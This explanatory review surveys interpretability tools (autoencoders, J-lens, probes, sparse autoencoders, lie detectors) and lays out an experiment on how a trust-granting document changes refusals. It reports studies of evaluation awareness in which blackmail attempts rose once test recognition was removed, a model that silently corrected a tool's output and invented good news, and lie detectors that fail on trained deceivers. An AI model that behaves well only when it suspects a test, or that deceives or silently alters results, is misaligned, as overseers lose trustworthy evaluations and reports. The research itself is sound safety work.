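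To see how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, described the activation at each one, and used a language model to classify whether each description referred to a test. They counted a response as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the language model's 97% of the time.

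Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one flagged token is enough to count a response. With 50 tokens per response, a judge that flagged tokens independently would reach 16% of responses by flagging only about one token in 290, and 26% by flagging one in 170. At the same per-token rates, 500-token responses would be flagged much more often. The researchers therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. They made three such comparisons.

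| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests and ordinary use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, 7 of which had no voiced suspicion; 4% in coding sessions by Anthropic staff |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Original and more realistic prompts | Equal or lower with realistic prompts on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

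The steering result doesn't show that the same representation was present without steering. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so any NLA that can recognise the direction should mention tests more often. But steering away from the direction also lowered voiced suspicion on the three tests where there was enough of it to measure, which connects the NLA's reading to what the model says.

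The other two comparisons change the text, so a verbaliser that recognised a chemistry exam question and added "benchmark" by association would also mention tests less often after a realistic rewording. The judge is meant to ignore descriptions of a task's format, but that doesn't prevent the verbaliser from guessing. Together, the comparisons are good evidence that activations encode whether a situation resembles a test, but weaker evidence that the model treats it as one.

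A low NLA reading doesn't rule out suspicion either. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens examined usually missed the short passage where the model voiced it, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage often showed no sign of suspicion.

### Why a fluent description can be wrong

NLA descriptions contain many details that are not in the text being described, and further training did not make these errors less common. Descriptions of a couplet about a carrot included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

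The training objective helps explain why, since it rewards descriptions that lead to the right vector whether or not they are true. The name of the wrong chronicle may bring the reconstruction closer than a vague phrase about history. Consistent with this, deleting false claims about the right subject worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false claims about something unrelated. Deleting true claims worsened it most. These differences appeared only on average, so researchers can't use them to check a single claim reliably.

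The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can add its own inferences and invent details. A linear probe can't do this, although it can still be misleading about what it measures. The verbaliser's initial training may also have influenced what it invents, because the model that wrote the training summaries was instructed to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

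They found that broad themes are more often right than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. A claim that the model suspects a trick can't be checked this way, and it may recur only because the verbaliser tends to describe certain situations as suspicious and repeats the same mistake at every token.

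NLAs can still be useful for finding hypotheses. In one exercise, Anthropic gave automated auditors a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with an NLA identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Auditors with an NLA still failed in most attempts, but their hypotheses can be worth having if they are easy to check.

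### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, uses a simpler reader that produces single words instead of descriptions. It builds on the logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers because it skips the changes that later layers would normally make to the activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix J, the average effect that a small change at one layer has on the final layer at the same token and later ones. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts. The score for each word in the vocabulary is then an entry of

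U · norm(J*h*)

where U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual normalisation.

Suppose the score for "orange" depends only on the first coordinate, and later layers usually add the second coordinate to the first. If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens gives an activation of (0, 3) a score of 0 for "orange". Multiplying the activation by J turns it into (3, 3), so the J-lens gives it a score of 3. The activation tends to make the model say "orange" at some point, even if the model won't say it in the current text.

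In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens word across a range of layers, until the next piece of "crookedly" replaced it in the last few. A topic appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction about it. With some wordings, merely mentioning a concept made it appear almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. A word in the J-lens may therefore reflect little more than its presence in the prompt.

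There is evidence that the model uses some of the words it represents but doesn't say. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8" without saying "spider", but "spider" appears in the J-lens. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". Similar swaps worked for 54% to 70% of 50 such questions, depending on the model. They also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "ant" direction probably wasn't just encoding the answer "6".

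The J-lens can also show how a model classifies a context document. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them in its reply and made up good news about interpretability research instead. While it read the results, the J-lens's top words included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", a term for text planted to manipulate a model. The reply alone would not have shown whether the model had overlooked the results or rejected them.

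The researchers used the blackmail scenario to test whether Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently when it recognises a test. They removed the directions for about 30 words and word pieces, such as "fictional" and "simulation", from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

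The first change is partly built into the method, because these directions make the model likely to say such words. The rise in blackmail is better evidence that recognizing the test restrained the model, since the method doesn't produce that rise by design. Removing an equal number of unrelated words would show whether general disruption contributed to it. The model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the edited runs, usually on ethical grounds.

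These words can be as easy to misread as an NLA's descriptions. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The word "hiding" appeared in the J-lens as the model called the tool. It more likely came from the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private, than from a plan to deceive, because the tool had not yet returned anything. *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example of the J-lens on an open model, but outsiders can't repeat the audits because Claude's activations are not public.

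### A partisan direction behind balanced answers

A model may also represent a property of political text that it has been trained not to show in its answers. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe from earlier work. The probe had been trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, using activations from layer 18 of the chat version. It separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935, with positive scores on the Republican side. Tam then gave 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", to the chat version and to the base model, which has had no training in following instructions.

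| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Typical political completion | Takes a side, which varies by prompt | Sets out facts or several viewpoints |

Tam concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, leaves the partisan structure intact and disconnects it from the output. The probe shows that the chat model can still tell partisan texts apart. But it was fitted to the chat model, so it can't establish what the base model represented, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores should therefore not be read as partisan. A second probe fitted to the base model would better test whether the same direction survived. The chat model was also trained on example instructions, so the comparison can't attribute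 the difference to human feedback alone.

The chat model's scores also have an uninformative zero point. They average 0.169, higher than the average for Republican tweets (0.080), even though the model's answers were balanced. Tam traced 0.114 of the 0.169 to a constant that does not depend on the prompt.

Tam also trained an SAE and found five features related to political arguments, such as attacks on President Biden. Some were active in the base model, but all five were zero in the chat model for every prompt. This type of SAE keeps only the 64 strongest of its 32,768 features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so a weaker trace of a political argument could remain in the activation without appearing in the results.

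The partisan direction still seems to be partly connected to the chat model's output. In the earlier work, steering the model along this direction could strengthen or neutralise partisan content, although it sometimes pushed the text the wrong way. A simpler explanation than a cut connection is that ordinary prompts no longer move the chat model far along the direction. A system prompt that describes the user's politics might move it further, and Tam warns that inferring and amplifying a user's partisan identity can bring partisan text back.

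The model has to recognise partisan language to avoid writing it, so none of this means that it has a concealed political opinion.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

When a model lies, the information it hides should directly contradict its answer. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four kinds of lie detector. One is a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning. Another is a classifier based on logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The other two are activation probes, including a new one, Did-You-Lie, from a family of probes that use a follow-up question.

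They first tested the detectors on lies that prompts had induced, with a wide range of motives, in 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The logprob classifier and both probes became much less accurate, though Did-You-Lie kept the most signal of the three. Only the judge that reads the reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5).

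That score depends partly on how the researchers chose the models. To confirm that each model believed the opposite of what it said, they read its reasoning. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its belief would have failed this check, but it would also have been the hardest for the judge to catch.

A lie detector that works when a prompt gives the model a reason to lie may not work on a model trained to lie. The prompt stays in the model's context, and probes can recognise types of system prompt almost perfectly, so the detector might learn to recognise the reason for lying, or the conflict it creates, instead of the falsehood. Varying the motives makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A model trained to lie may have no such prompt in its context, so a detector that relied on one could miss its lies.

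Training also changes the weights, so a direction that marked lies before training may no longer mark them. A model that has practised a false answer many times might also produce it without retrieving the true one, which would leave little conflict for a probe to detect. The study's results don't show which of these explanations is right.

More capable models are more likely to know the correct answer and to follow a prompt consistently, so their prompted lies are cleaner examples. A detector could improve for that reason alone, which is why better performance on these models isn't conclusive either.

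It's also harder to tell whether a model trained to deceive is lying. Researchers can check a prompted lie by removing the prompt and seeing how the model answers. But training may change what the model represents as true, and then its false answers are mistakes rather than lies. Cooney and colleagues found that existing models trained to deceive often couldn't be counted as lying for this reason. Detectors that seemed to miss lies in earlier studies may therefore have been tested on mistakes.

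Even the score of 0.82 would be too low for routine monitoring. If 10 of 1,000 answers were lies, and the detector were right about 82% of both lies and honest answers, it would catch about 8 lies and raise about 178 false alarms. Fewer than 1 in 20 alarms would be real. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Asking the model

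Asking a model how a system prompt or document affected its answer would be much easier than examining its internals, but the reply need not draw on any knowledge of its own computation. A model can usually give a plausible reply by rereading the prompt. For example, if its system prompt tells it to be cautious, it can reply that this made its advice more cautious, but anyone else who read the prompt and the answer could say the same.

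Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's account of how it wrote a creative text is not a valid example of introspection. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues similarly argue in *Me, Myself, and π* that tests of introspection often fail to distinguish it from general knowledge.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection, under which a process must give more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. A model can infer a high temperature from its own erratic text, but so can another model that reads the text. The models appeared to introspect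 under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

In experiments, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. This is some evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting itself, but it does not show that the model knows why it behaves as it does.

Anthropic's concept-injection experiments give the best evidence that models can sometimes report an internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter adds a direction for a concept to the model's activations, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought. To succeed, the model must say it notices something, name the right concept, do so before its own words could reveal the concept, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. This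 is far from reliable, but the successes are hard to explain as guesses based on the prompt, since nothing in the text reveals the concept.

The J-lens experiments help explain which information reaches such reports. The researchers split each concept's direction into a part made up of a few J-lens words and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. When the model had silently chosen an item, such as a sport, replacing the J-lens part with that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5%. A model may therefore be able to report only a small part of what it represents. This also means that an NLA description could capture 80% of an activation's variance and still miss the part that affects what the model says.

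Reports of injected thoughts can also be mistaken. The researchers injected nothing but began Claude's reply for it with a claim to have detected an injected thought, and its most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" also appeared in the J-lens while the model read the question, so the answer may have reflected something in its activations, although the claim that somebody had put it there was false.

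An independent researcher failed to reproduce the concept-injection result on Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open-weight chat models. None of 400 trials met the four conditions, and none of 80 trials without an injection produced a false alarm. Weak injections left the model coherent but unable to name the concept, while strong ones made it repeat the concept in gibberish. A finer search over injection strengths and layers didn't reproduce the result either.

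The trials used only two concepts, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If the true success rate at one of these settings were 20%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about 1%, so the result is fairly strong evidence against a similar ability at the settings tested. However, the researcher used a compressed version of the model and different injection software, either of which might have affected the result. The researcher tentatively suggests that something in Anthropic's training produces the ability. Another possibility is that open models detect part of the signal but don't report it, since other experiments found that large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying it.

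Injecting a concept is also a poor substitute for a real system prompt, which changes many activations at once and stays in the context, where the model can read it. A model might correctly report one of these changes while another determined its answer. An experiment with Spanish passages shows how this can happen. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations, the model said the passage was in French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

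## How should the effect of a particular prompt or document be tested?

Suppose a company adds a two-page document to every chat with its AI assistant. The document describes the user as a trusted colleague who has spent ten years on the security team and handles confidential material carefully. The company wants to know whether the document changes what the model refuses, and whether it could predict that change from readings taken inside the model before it answers. This experiment and its results are invented.

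### Documents and questions

Comparing runs with and without the document isn't enough to show whether what it says about the user affects refusal. The document also adds over a thousand tokens, introduces a topic and moves the question further from the start of the input, and any of these could affect refusal too. The experiment therefore has six conditions, and the document always comes before the question.

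| Condition | Purpose | Borderline questions refused (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Gives the usual refusal rate | 50% |
| The document | Gives the rate to be explained | 35% |
| Unrelated document of equal length, such as a history of canals | Measures the effect of length and position | 43% |
| The document's words in random order | Measures the effect of topic and vocabulary | 42% |
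| Paraphrase | Tests whether particular phrases matter | 36% |
| Opposite claim, that colleagues don't trust the user | Tests whether the effect follows the meaning | 52% |

If a document lowers the refusal rate by 15 points and an unrelated one lowers it by 7, only 8 points reflect the document's particular content. Unrelated text could plausibly cause such a drop. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models generally refused less often when they could retrieve outside material, and that a safety prompt did not fully reverse this. Those models also received instructions to search and summarise, which may explain part of the drop.

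Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that the topic of retrieved documents, their arrangement and the density of harmful text in them could also make models refuse harmless questions. A document about a security team might mention malware, unlike a history of canals. The shuffled version contains the same words as the original, so a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, can't tell the two apart. In the invented results, the shuffled version lowers refusals about as much as the unrelated document does, so vocabulary doesn't explain the other 8 points. But scrambled text is strange, which might itself affect refusals. A less disruptive control would keep the sentences intact but have them describe someone other than the user.

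Testing a document that makes the opposite claim is useful because any description of a user might make a model more cautious, as in the experiments by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. Here, the trusting and distrusting documents move refusal in opposite directions relative to the unrelated one, so general caution can't be the whole explanation.

The questions should include 40 harmless ones, such as how to reset a router; 120 borderline ones, such as how to test whether a colleague's password is weak; and 40 that the model should refuse whoever asks, such as how to write ransomware. The harmless questions show whether a document makes the model refuse too much, and the disallowed ones show whether it weakens limits that should hold regardless of trust. Most of the questions are borderline because those leave the most room for refusals to rise or fall.

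Testers should ask each question many times in each condition. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 responses to each, across four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got responses with different labels (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five runs. Some of those changes came from the judge that labelled the responses. Switching judges lowered the share of unstable requests for Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 27.3%. The same judge should therefore label every condition, and it should not see which document the model received.

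If a model refuses a question half the time, the refusal rate estimated from 20 responses has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Averaged over 120 such questions, the difference between two conditions has a standard error from sampling of 1.4 points, so an effect of 8 points would be easy to detect. It is less certain how far that effect would apply to other questions or documents, and testing this would require several versions of each document.

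### Taking the readings

A chat prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers record the activation at the marker's last token, by which point the model has processed both the document and the question. This token is the same in every condition, so differences in the activation can't come from the token itself. Its position changes when there is no document, so the main comparison is with an unrelated document of equal length.

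The readings could be projections onto the refusal direction and a direction for trust in the user, along with the output of a probe trained to predict refusals. CKA would be unsuitable because it ignores a shift shared by all tokens. The researchers should fit every direction on questions and documents not used in the test, including some long documents, since even neutral instructions can change the geometry of refusal.

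Researchers should also make each direction from several wordings. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Noël combined six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, while keeping the task identical. Two directions made from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions made from different pairs of framings. The wording also determined whether larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more or less aware of tests, and the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.988 to 0.939. These correlations cover only four models, but two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

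A reading must be tested on data that played no part in choosing it. All versions of a question should stay together in either the training or the test data, because a probe trained on a question under one document may recognise it under another. The layer must also be chosen without the test data. If the AUCs at 32 layers varied independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the one furthest from 0.5 would typically differ from it by about 0.12, even though no layer contained any relevant information. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing layers using only the training data.

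Testing a meaningless direction shows how much of a score such choices can produce. Noël took a published method for detecting awareness of tests and randomly flipped the labels that gave its direction meaning, leaving everything else unchanged. These directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, random directions stayed near an AUC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. That study scored each layer separately, while the method Noël examined kept the best score from all layers. The data also affect the score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the range for random directions that matched the spread of the activations extended up to 0.94. The researchers in our experiment would therefore need to run this control on their own prompts.

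### Beating a forecast from the text

An internal reading may predict refusal only because it reflects the words in the prompt. Noël found that a bag-of-words classifier could separate the harmful and harmless instructions in a widely used refusal dataset with an AUC of 0.993, and that length alone gave 0.799. Probes tested on this dataset may therefore rely on vocabulary or length, and a high score isn't enough to rule that out.

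The reading should therefore be compared with predictors that receive only the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses four such predictors and tests them on the same data splits as its probes. Two count short sequences of characters or words, one uses 14 statistics such as text length and punctuation, and one averages the tokens' vectors before the first layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter rule. Its text predictors receive the text up to the character where the researchers record the activation, and a probe counts as better only if it significantly outperforms both main text predictors.

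Published comparisons differ in how much the activations add beyond the text. *Why2Speak* found that probes were modestly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes beat a classifier that read the responses by 0.01 to 0.03 in AUC for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama.

Internal readings have also had clear successes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe items that safety classifiers had missed. The probes caught 29% to 81% of these items, while a predictor based on the text's surface features caught 7% to 56%. The probes did better by at least 21.6 points in every comparison. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that its probes did much better than word statistics. It treats word statistics as a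 lower bound and also compares its probes with language models that read the text, which would be a harder test in our experiment too.

The researchers can also forecast refusals from how often the model refused each question after the unrelated document. It will probably refuse the same questions with the colleague document. To be useful for predicting which questions the model refuses, the internal reading must improve on this forecast as well.

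### Prediction between and within conditions

A reading can separate two conditions perfectly without predicting which questions the model refuses in either. The next table uses new invented numbers with a much larger effect. It covers 100 questions, each asked once with the unrelated document and once with the colleague document.

| Condition | Reading | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated document | 4 | 50 | 40 |
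| Unrelated document | 3 | 50 | 40 |
| Colleague document | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Colleague document | 1 | 50 | 10 |

Every reading with the unrelated document is above every reading with the colleague document, so the reading identifies the condition with an AUC of 1. Over all 200 cases, it also predicts refusal with an AUC of 0.80. But within each condition, the model refuses as many questions at the higher reading as at the lower one, so the AUC is 0.5. A label stating which document was present would also have an overall AUC of 0.80, so the activations add nothing to the label for predicting refusals.

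Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar gap in real models. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier step's answer with a wrong one. At the best layer, a probe could tell altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. It still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training data. But its AUC for predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer was only 0.47 to 0.53.

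The result is less conclusive about whether the activations contain any information about failure. Goel and colleagues used a probe trained to detect the alteration, and a probe trained on failures might have done better. They also counted a failure only if the model solved the unaltered version. The ordinary chat models solved 23% to 31% of the unaltered versions, which left few cases for measuring the probe's accuracy.

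Researchers can keep differences between items from inflating a prediction's apparent accuracy by comparing attempts at the same item. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) subtracts each problem's average activation and measures how often a successful attempt scores higher than a failed attempt at the same problem. Its readings come from the responses, so they vary between attempts. In our experiment, we take the reading before the response, so it is the same for all 20 responses to a prompt, apart from small rounding differences. It can predict how often the model will refuse the question, but not which of the 20 responses will be refusals.

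The closest equivalent is to replace the unrelated document with the colleague document and calculate how much the reading and the refusal rate change for each question. If the reading predicts the document's effect on individual questions, the two changes should be correlated across questions.

Repeated sampling is especially important for this test. Suppose the true change in refusal rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across questions. With 20 responses per condition, sampling adds noise of about 16 points, so even a perfect reading could correlate with the measured changes at only about 0.69. With 100 responses per condition, the limit rises to about 0.90.

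### Testing whether the reading matters

If the reading passes these tests, the researchers can test whether the document lowers refusals by changing the reading. They keep the colleague document in place, reset the reading for each question to its value with the unrelated document, and sample new responses. In the original invented results, the colleague document lowered refusals from 43% to 35%. If the reset raised them to 37%, the reading would account for 2 of the 8 points, or 25%. With 20 responses per question, a 2-point rise would be hard to distinguish from chance, but 100 responses per question would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points. A low share would not be surprising, since Ghosh's truth probes predicted answers well but accounted for little of a persona's effect.

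They should also try the opposite intervention, by giving the model the unrelated document and setting the reading to the value it has with the colleague document, to see whether the model refuses less often.

Both interventions need controls that use random directions. Resetting the projection along a random direction would be too weak a control, because the document probably changes that projection very little. The researchers should instead add random vectors of the same length as the change they made along the real direction. They should test many random vectors, since any one of them might happen to affect refusal.

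Even then, random vectors affect a model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) added 50 large random vectors, one at a time, to a small Qwen model. The responses generally stayed on task, but the variety of their words fell by about a third. Suppressing three chosen features together, with a similar overall distortion, caused codes to replace the content of recipes and instructions in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random vectors. In our experiment, we would also need to check whether the responses remain coherent and whether the harmless questions still get normal answers.

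Patching can test more of the internal state than a single reading can. *DISTRACT* (2026), a study of models that locate objects in videos from a description, replaces activations with zeros or with activations from runs with correct, neutral or unrelated text. Here, activations from a run with the paraphrase should preserve the colleague document's effect, while activations from a run with the unrelated document should reduce it. If both replacements had the same effect, it would probably come from the disruption caused by copying, not from anything the activations encode about trust.

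### How reliable are SAE features?

The researchers could look for SAE features with labels such as "trust" or "colleagues" instead of making a direction, and then measure how the document changes those features' activations. Three studies from 2026 give reasons to test such features carefully.

In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to replicate Anthropic's work on SAE features using Llama 3.1 8B (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*). They had about 32,000 labelled features for each of the model's 32 layers. The basic method worked. When they amplified a feature labelled as mentions of coffee, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

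Other features behaved less predictably. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. A feature labelled as references to coffee seemed to respond to the letters "coff". It was also active on "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on over 96% of tokens.

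Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the results don't show how often such failures occur. Each steering example is also a single continuation generated with some randomness, and any small disturbance might have turned baseball into soccer. The evidence for the "coff" feature is stronger because its activity and its steering effect agree.

The May study, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, examined whether a label based on the text that activates a feature also describes what the feature does. They chose a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. They added the feature at different strengths while the model answered eight questions about its identity, and collected 12 responses per question at each strength.

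| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply caused them. At a steering strength of +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Damage to the text is part of the explanation, since only 12 of the 96 responses at that strength passed a check for repetition and word variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

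Suppressing one feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, the share of responses in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and most of these responses were coherent. It isn't clear how common such features are, because a search of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent example, and steering had often damaged the text there too. In our experiment, we should try several steering strengths and read the responses before concluding that a "trust" feature causes trust.

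*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, October 2026) measured how features change when a request stays the same but its presentation changes, using 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs from eight models. In all 27, adding context or reformatting the request caused larger recurring changes than small edits to punctuation or wording. A long document may therefore change many features even if nothing in it concerns the user, so feature measurements need the same control as the refusal rate, a comparison with an unrelated document.

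Mei and Ma also trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then kept the classifiers fixed while varying how the prompts were presented. The AUC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed. Setting about 20 features back to their original values reversed roughly 72% of the resulting errors. These tests altered only the input to the classifiers, so they don't show whether the same features affect what the models refuse.

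### When only the outputs are available

Researchers who can't access a model's activations can still run all six conditions, with the same questions and repeated sampling. They can find out whether the document changes refusals, whether the change depends on the document's claim about the user, and how well a predictor that sees only the text can forecast the change, but not whether the model encodes trust in the user or whether such an encoding affects its answers. They should run the conditions in random order over the same period, because the provider may update the model during the experiment.

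If the provider reveals token probabilities, measuring the probability that a response starts with a typical refusal word can detect smaller changes than counting refusals can. This measure needs checking against full responses, because the document might change how the model phrases a refusal.

Researchers need to measure refusals directly, even if they also ask the model whether it trusts the user. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), assigning personas strongly changed the personality traits that models reported on questionnaires but had little consistent effect on their behaviour. Models told to be agreeable described themselves as agreeable, but their sycophancy on a separate task did not reliably indicate whether they had been given that persona. A model could likewise call the user a trusted colleague and still refuse the same questions as it did without the prompt.
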